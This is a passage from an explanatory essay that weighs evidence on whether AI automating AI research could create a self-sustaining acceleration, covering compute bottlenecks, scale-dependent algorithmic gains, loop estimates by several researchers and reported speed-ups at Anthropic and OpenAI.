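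Public records had not shown the same change in algorithmic efficiency by then. METR examined seven long-running records of optimisation, including the NanoGPT speedrun, Stockfish and file compression, and found no clear acceleration in any of them, though AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, so it could be one large spurt.

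## Limits set by experimental compute and by scale

Even if many improvements remain undiscovered, researchers can rarely tell which ideas work by reasoning alone. They have to train models with and without each change, which takes chips. If AI takes over the research while the supply of chips stays fixed, a company could soon have a thousand times as much research labour but no more compute for testing ideas. The effect on ε depends on how well extra research labour can substitute for experiments.

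### How far researchers can replace experiments

Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose a developer always buys the mix of labour and compute that gives it the most research for its money. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the developer raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. When σ is above one, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the research.

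With experimental compute X and labour L, the standard formula for a constant σ is

effort = (w · X^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As σ approaches one, this becomes X^w · L^(1−w), the formula behind the corrected historical estimates.

Suppose labour and compute both start at 1 and have equal weights, so that 1% more labour raises research effort by 0.5%. If the returns to research, r, are 2.4, the product of r and labour's weight starts at 2.4 × 0.5, or 1.2. With β at 0.5 and each generation ten times as efficient as the last, this gives an ε of 1.14. Labour then grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same.

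| σ | Growth in research effort | Effect of a further 1% of labour on effort | ε afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | 0.97% | 1.91 |
| 1 | 32 times | 0.50% | 1.14 |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 0.20% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.001% | 0.32 |

The last column keeps each generation's improvement at tenfold. If the improvements shrank, ε would move closer to one but stay on the same side of it.

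If labour substitutes easily for experiments, it gradually takes over from them and the loop gets stronger, but if it substitutes poorly, extra researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do. In the row for 0.83, effort grows tenfold, but ε drops below one when labour has grown only about fivefold. Research could therefore be much faster than before while its growth rate was already falling.

For any σ below one, effort also has a ceiling, however much labour is added. In this example the ceiling is 32 times the starting level when σ is 0.83, and twice that level when σ is 0.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that such a ceiling eventually stops the acceleration, however high r is. The only exception is when ideas get easier to find as methods improve (β below zero), but then a fixed team of people could cause an explosion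 without help from AI.

Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model, so if compute and labour are strong complements, passing both of his tests would not guarantee lasting acceleration.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to five or six times its current pace if it also held there. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

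Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from changes in prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using so much more compute per researcher that compute's share of their spending rises, the two inputs are substitutes. σ is the slope of a log-log graph of compute per employee against the ratio of wages to compute prices. They found a slope of 2.58, well above one.

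They then assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than a certain amount of compute. The number of such experiments they can run depends on research compute divided by training compute. Training runs have grown so quickly that a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive, even relative to wages, yet companies have not cut back on experiments enough to reduce the share of spending that goes to them. This suggests that researchers and experiments are complements, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

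| Data | σ with research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below one, while the main estimate is above it. A different way of pricing chips can therefore remove the evidence that the inputs are substitutes, although 0.89 is too close to one to show that they are complements.

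The data are too weak to settle the matter. No company publishes a yearly figure for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so every change in experiments per researcher in their data comes from headcount. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

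Headcounts include sales and office staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements, and the formula treats all researchers as equally good. Adding training compute to the first version changed its estimate, which should not have happened if that version were right. This is some reason to prefer the second version, but both could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

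### Cheaper experiments, smaller experiments and better judgement

Forethought's Tom Davidson points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This effect couldn't move the historical estimates across the threshold, because they assumed a σ of one, but it matters much more when σ is below one. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles whatever σ is. Neither input is then a bottleneck, and the loop accelerates if r is above one.

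This works only if experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability. If they have to keep up with the best models, the gain cancels out, because better algorithms raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the final training run by the same factor. Training and inference efficiency also have to improve together. Experiments mostly involve training, while AI researchers depend on how much compute it takes to run a finished model. With a low σ, whichever efficiency improves more slowly limits the rate of progress.

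Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments can't be essential, because they have become scarcer and algorithmic progress has not slowed. They are scarcer because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, suspects that Davidson overlooks how much a "small" experiment has grown. A test on a few hundred top-end chips is small compared with a leading training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago, and it may be large enough to show what works at scale. If so, growing compute sustained past progress even though experiments shrank relative to the largest runs.

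Small experiments can still replace large ones if researchers learn to extrapolate from them. In the standard example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from much smaller models. Whitfill and Wu represent this skill with a multiplier. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest run is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But the multiplier affects whether growth is explosive only if it keeps rising.

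In the example with σ at 0.83, one further thousandfold gain in extrapolation would still raise the ceiling on research effort from 32 to 32,000 times the starting level. Compute would eventually limit research, but perhaps only after most of the possible progress had happened.

Better judgement also reduces the need for tests, because researchers choose more promising ideas. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. The median guess was six times faster. Estimates of σ from manufacturing miss this effect because they count workers without regard to ability. The TasteVal results suggest that AI's judgement about experiments is improving quickly. A sceptic would answer that judgement can remove only wasted experiments, and that once every test is well chosen,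 harder problems still need more tests and progress slows again.

Davidson also doubts that standard estimates of σ apply here, because they come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied perhaps twofold. A software explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to one, possibly because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and one, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. His earlier work on the software explosion assumed a σ of one, which he now considers slightly too high.

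These arguments make a ceiling of two or three times today's pace hard to believe, but they don't show that there is no ceiling. The disagreement about experiment size is also unresolved. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and conclude that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether experiments do need it.

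### Gains that grow with scale

The size of training runs may also limit the loop, even if testing required no compute. If most past gains came from scale-dependent improvements, algorithmic efficiency rose partly because training runs grew, and it would rise more slowly once they stopped growing.

Anson Ho's 2024 estimate implies that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They ran ablation tests, replacing one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the compute.

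The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. On a logarithmic scale, the joint gain was about two-thirds of the sum of the separate gains. Adding up slopes from separate optimisation problems could therefore overestimate ε. If the same overlap applied there, ten problems with a slope of 0.12 each would give a total of about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

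Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for three improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, so at small scale they could account for 1.9 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude in Ho's estimate.

To look for the rest, they trained models of several sizes. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of leading models in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. By contrast, a transformer without the later improvements needed more compute than a modern one by nearly the same factor at every size.

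Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gives a much larger total.

| Source of the gain | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements assumed to help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 times | 100% |

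The first two gains grow with scale, so 88% of the reconstructed progress depended on larger training runs. Ho's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the reconstructed total, and the difference remains unexplained.

The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-2, and the extrapolation spans so many orders of magnitude that a small error in a slope becomes a very large error in the result. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share that depends on scale hardly changed between the two versions, so it is probably more reliable than the total, though it may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs have a constant two-fold advantage, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*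 cites two studies in which that advantage grew with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

Scale-dependent gains also make the growth rate of A depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM trained with the same compute, but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer if their advantage over it is a constant factor of two. Someone who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even though the design hadn't changed.

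Using an earlier version of the results, Forethought calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, rather than about every 7, if training compute had been held at 10¹⁸ operations. For the same research effort, that nearly halves r, a reduction similar to the one Davidson had already made for training runs that stop getting larger.

### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what scale dependence could do to the loop. Let C stand for capability and T for training compute. The usual assumption is C = A · T, so a tenfold gain in either input has the same effect. In the extreme model,

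C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capability as long as A is below T. Beyond that point, the training runs are too small for further algorithmic improvements to help, and capability stays at T².

Suppose T is 10,000, A starts at 10 and ε is 1.2. Efficiency rises tenfold and then 15.8-fold, to about 1,600. The next generation finds methods that could raise it to 43,600, but only the first 10,000 is usable, so capability rises 6.3-fold and then stops. Measured by what the methods save at the available scale, ε has dropped from 1.2 to zero. The earlier generations would have given no sign of this limit. Doubling the training compute at this point would quadruple capability, because it would also make part of the unused algorithmic gain usable.

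Real progress has not been this extreme. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from Gundlach's work that pretraining efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the slower rate is a little under half the faster one, so fixing training compute would have slowed progress without ending it. When training runs stop growing, the transformer keeps its advantage, but that advantage no longer increases automatically. The loop would then need a steady supply of new inventions, and an ε estimated while compute was growing would be too high.

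### Whether research would adapt to fixed compute

Past improvements may have favoured large training runs because researchers expected runs to get larger. A company that plans to have ten times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best at today's scale. It also can't easily discover or test methods that need far more compute than it has. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute were limited for a long time, people or AI systems would look for ways to get more from the same training run. If so, the historical record understates what the loop could achieve on fixed hardware.

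The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support, since its contestants achieved a 33-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, although most of it came from adopting known techniques. DeepSeek is another possible example. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) reports that it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that performed no better. Scarcity may well have encouraged this efficiency, although some of DeepSeek's most important methods, including mixture of experts, work best in large models.

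Even if compute stayed fixed, a loop that began today would have training runs about a hundred million times larger than the 10¹⁸ operations in Forethought's calculation. Forethought suggests that each new scale makes a different set of improvements available, so a loop that started after a large build-out of compute might find many that nobody had been able to explore. Scale dependence could therefore make an explosion either more or less likely. Measurements support the case for slower progress, but we can only guess how many improvements remain unexplored.

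### Finding large-scale improvements with small experiments

If the most valuable improvements help only in large runs, researchers may also need large runs to discover them. Josephson argues this in an article for Epoch AI, based on his work with Sanderson and colleagues. They divided past innovations into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scale. Three of the first kind, including layer normalisation, together made a small GPT-2-style model 3.5 times more efficient to train.

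For the second kind, Sanderson and colleagues relied mostly on published results. They put the gain at 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, about sevenfold for mixture of experts and five- to sevenfold for sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. Multiplying these gains and comparing the product with 3.5 on a logarithmic scale gives such innovations a share of about 85%, close to the result from Gundlach and colleagues. That is a large majority, though lower than Josephson's guess that they account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains. The comparison covers only a handful of innovations.

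The experiments add little to the case. They tested only one innovation of the second kind, multi-query attention, which made training no more efficient. But it is meant to save memory when a finished model runs, which the experiments didn't measure, so the result doesn't show that its benefit was absent at small scale. Engineers can also calculate how much memory it will save in a large model without training one, so it is a poor example of an improvement that only a large experiment could reveal.

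A more basic objection is that researchers can discover an improvement at small scale even if it helps most at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that people often first identify such innovations in small experiments. The smaller of the two original transformers took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, roughly a thirty-millionth of 10²⁶, and it beat the best older systems at translating English into German. A method's advantage can vary with model size, as long as it varies predictably enough for researchers to see the trend in a few small models.

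The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are an example, since they detected the transformer's growing advantage using tiny models. But the researchers knew what to look for, and their total halved between versions, which shows how imprecise such a forecast can be. A developer might accept that imprecision when the expected gain is a hundredfold, but if the expected gain is 20%, the same error could hide whether the change helps at all, and the developer would need larger experiments to find out.

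## Estimates of the whole loop and the acceleration seen at AI companies

All these limits act together at a real company, so measuring one of them can't show how strong the loop is. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the whole loop using their condition that the product of three terms must be more than one: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

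### The 15% threshold

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the returns to research are one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e. The product then exceeds one if the middle term, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

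Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On this calculation, the loop would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that gain, so Cunningham and colleagues use an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies could not yet show that AI made engineers faster. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the engineers Anthropic surveyed put their gain at fourfold. Averaged over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. The three terms then multiply to 0.56, a little over half the value at which the loop would sustain itself.

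Only the first row of the next table is their result. The other rows put different inputs into the same formula.

| Inputs | Gain per point | Threshold | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, research effort fivefold | 9% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Researchers are twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
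| Labour has a weight of 0.6 in research effort | 5% | 15% | 0.34 |
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |

The second row uses Ho's best guess for efficiency growth with post-training included, which raises the product above one. With the other inputs unchanged, any efficiency growth above about sevenfold a year would do the same. But research effort is probably growing faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows more than about 3.7-fold a year, the product stays below one even if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

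The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it as a claim that AI helps as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, and describes that as very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

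Even if the fourfold figure were correct, it would describe only people's work, and labour is just one input to research. Greenblatt's figures imply a weight of 0.6 for labour, which lowers the gain per point to 5%. The product would then stay at about 0.7 even if efficiency grew tenfold a year.

Averaging over all 16 points may understate the recent gain. If the first eight points made researchers only 20% more productive and the last eight did the rest, the recent gain would be about 15% a point, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but could become so before long.

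They also describe a second way to estimate the middle term, from spending. A 2023 Epoch AI study implies that one point on the index is worth roughly 15–30% more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the response of research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, that share would have to exceed about half at the top of the range and 100%, which is impossible, at the bottom. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the required share falls to between a quarter and a half. This estimate therefore can't settle whether the loop would sustain itself until companies publish the share.

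### Two ratios that both have to exceed one

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, since neither can make up for the other. He expresses each requirement as a ratio that must exceed one.

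Efficiency here mainly means how little compute a finished model needs for a given task, since that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, into a rate of 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The logarithm of the efficiency growth rate is 1.07 times that of the staff growth rate.

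Capability is harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and credits 46% of that growth to software rather than to more training compute. He then uses the spread in how long people took on the 96 tasks behind METR's measurements to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a capability ratio of 3.45.

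| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The simulations draw each input at random from a range based on published evidence. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of them, but Tadepalli says this figure is not an estimate of its probability, because the data are too weak and too old to support one. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since its ratio is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs combined would remove 24%. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

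The model omits experimental compute, and including it could easily lower the efficiency ratio by 7%, which would take it below one. If experimental compute were added with Greenblatt's weight of 0.4 and fourfold annual growth, and chips were then held fixed, the ratio would fall to about 0.5. The model also omits factors that would favour acceleration. If an AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that one task, and the historical data don't show how large such a gain could be.

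### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Combined with the other inputs from Cunningham and colleagues, his range implies that each point on the index adds only 1.5–3% to research effort, so 16 points made researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, which overlaps with this range.

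A fourfold gain also leaves the loop about five times too weak if labour has a weight of only one-third. The loop is ten times too weak only if labour has that weight and the gain is just twofold. Both figures assume that efficiency grows about threefold a year. If it grew tenfold a year, the weakest of these combinations would leave the loop about five times too weak instead of ten.

Naam relies largely on OpenAI's records of the research tasks its staff gave to AI. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. Extrapolating from benchmark scores puts the task length for that success rate at about four hours for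 GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which is 16 and 44 times as long as in OpenAI's own research. Naam also notes that models take part in or lead more than 90% of Anthropic's research tasks but, according to the company's chart, complete none autonomously.

This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how long AI can work alone, but weaker evidence about the elasticity, ε. A researcher who has to correct an agent every 15 minutes may still get twice as much done, and ε depends on how much that gain grows as the agent improves. The gain could grow quickly even if the agent's autonomy is low.

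OpenAI's later figures do show a rise. By October its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help, twice the March rate. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each hour of human work in a task, this doubling means that its time horizon, the typical length of task it can complete, grew 1.9-fold in seven months. At that rate the time horizon doubles about every seven and a half months, compared with the 131 days Tadepalli uses, and his capability ratio would fall from 3.45 to about 2, still above one. The assumption of constant risk is crude. OpenAI's success rates seem to fall more slowly with task length than it implies, in which case the time horizon grew faster than this.

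### Faster progress at Anthropic

Calibrations like these rely mostly on data from before AI agents did much research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, provides more recent evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimates AI's share at 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

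*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. If these points are worth as much effective compute as Epoch's, effective compute went from growing tenfold a year to growing nearly ninetyfold. If training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, the whole change came from algorithmic efficiency, in the broad sense that includes data and post-training. Efficiency growth would then have jumped from under threefold to more than twentyfold a year. The conversion is rough, but it shows that a change of slope on a logarithmic index can mean a large change in growth rate. It doesn't show that r has risen, because the effort behind those gains rose too.

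Many people expected less acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

Anthropic's employees report a bigger change than the index shows. Those using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling reaches the threshold of 15% per index point if the index rose by no more than 4.5 points between the two models, which is about eight weeks of progress at the new pace. If the gap was three months of progress, the gain would be roughly 10% a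 point, close to the earlier average and below the threshold. The answers come from informal polls and interviews, and they too cover only labour.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further progress. This finding would be very useful evidence on experimental compute, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish said that publishing the removed evidence would risk giving other companies a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

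Anthropic's faster progress may be a delayed gain from large-scale reasoning training, rather than a result of AI speeding up research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it began training models to reason. No one credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a similar amount.

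Others attribute the change to one unusually strong model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more training compute than the trend would predict, in which case progress could slow again as compute returns to the trend. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models METR saw rule this out. Those models don't rule out a jump combined with a lasting change of pace. According to dprkay, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the chart well.

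### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The figures OpenAI published in November 2026 cover a different part of training. They give the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham get the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these losses, which fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

The ratio is so large partly because the first line is nearly flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, almost entirely through post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

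On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's apparent acceleration looks like catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If research advances at a constant rate, but two years of it reaches the models only during the following eight months, along with the research done in those months, the models will improve four times as fast as the research during that period. This explanation fits fairly well with OpenAI's account, which credits long-running research and investment in compute more than automation.

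The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample is small. Ord has raised the possibility of a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Having both a loss curve and a capability index for one company could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so a speed-up caused by reasoning training should appear in the capability index but not in the loss. That is what happened at OpenAI in 2024. A speed-up caused by AI researchers could appear in both, because they can work on either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

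### What an acceleration can show

Even if METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, the product of the three terms could be less than one. As in the generation model, the loop would then still multiply the rate of growth that comes from chips and staff, here by 1 / (1 − product).

If AI contributed nothing to research before October 2025 and caused all of the acceleration since then, a product of just 0.47 would be enough for progress to settle at 1.9 times the old pace. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to products from 0.33 to 0.64. The 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues obtained falls within this range and would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast. Their calibration, in which the loop dies away when outside inputs stop growing, therefore predicts that AI would roughly double the pace of progress.

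These figures are too low if AI was already helping before October 2025 or if the pace is still rising. They are also based on a constant product, although it has probably been increasing.

On an index that is logarithmic in effective compute, a one-time speed-up makes the trend steeper but still straight afterwards, whereas a loop above the threshold makes it keep bending upwards. According to nostalgebraist, the data for both companies look roughly straight on each side of the break. This counts slightly against a strong loop, but there are too few models since late 2025 to detect a gentle bend.

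Even a clear bend could have other causes. With ε at 1.2 and nothing else growing, effective compute can rise by factors of 10, 16, 28 and 53. An ε of 0.8 produces the same four increases if training compute also grows 2.5-fold, then 3-fold, then 3.8-fold between generations, or if a new training method adds the same factors. The two cases differ only after these outside contributions end, when the next two increases would be 118-fold and 308-fold with ε at 1.2, but 24-fold and 13-fold with ε at 0.8.

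Even without holding its chips and staff constant, a company could help by publishing how much of each went into successive models, so that others could subtract the growth those inputs explain. METR found that the growth of training compute did not speed up at Anthropic, which rules out one alternative explanation for the acceleration there. But growth may still have sped up in the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers, which matters just as much to the search for better algorithms.

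### Acceleration on checkable tasks

Public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as the models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Salvaggio has a more basic objection to METR's evidence: benchmark questions have answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning trains models on such problems, so their scores can rise quickly while they remain poor at judging which question to ask or when to abandon an approach. He cites the open-ended research test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did the engineering well but the research badly.

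Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI models can improve quickly at tasks whose results can be checked. In its test of speeding up a training program, the speedup rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's overall progress became about twice as fast over a similar period. Its *When AI builds itself* says that the company does not yet have an AI system that can design and develop its own successor.

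Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Suppose efficiency rises by 1, 1.2 and 1.44 orders of magnitude over three generations. A narrow capability that gains 15 points per order of magnitude would improve by 15, 18 and 21.6 points. A broad capability might gain 10 points per order of magnitude in the first generation, with that rate falling by a fifth each generation because the data it needs are scarce. It would improve by 10, 9.6 and 9.2 points, so its progress would slow even as algorithmic progress sped up.

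They consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, AI could solve old problems in mathematics while progress remains slow in fields where nobody can quickly check the results. Naam expects much the same, and cites OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the motion of fluids, as an example of AI that is already superhuman in a narrow domain.

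If finding better algorithms takes only skills whose results a computer can score, algorithmic efficiency could improve much faster than everything else. If the larger gains depend on research taste, progress in those skills alone would slow down once optimisation had found the improvements it could. The same chips would still do more work, but the next generation of AI systems would be little better at the part of research that was holding progress back.

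A narrow system might also discover how to become more general. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers how to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning after its release. Either discovery would reduce the need for the scarce data that had limited its broad abilities.
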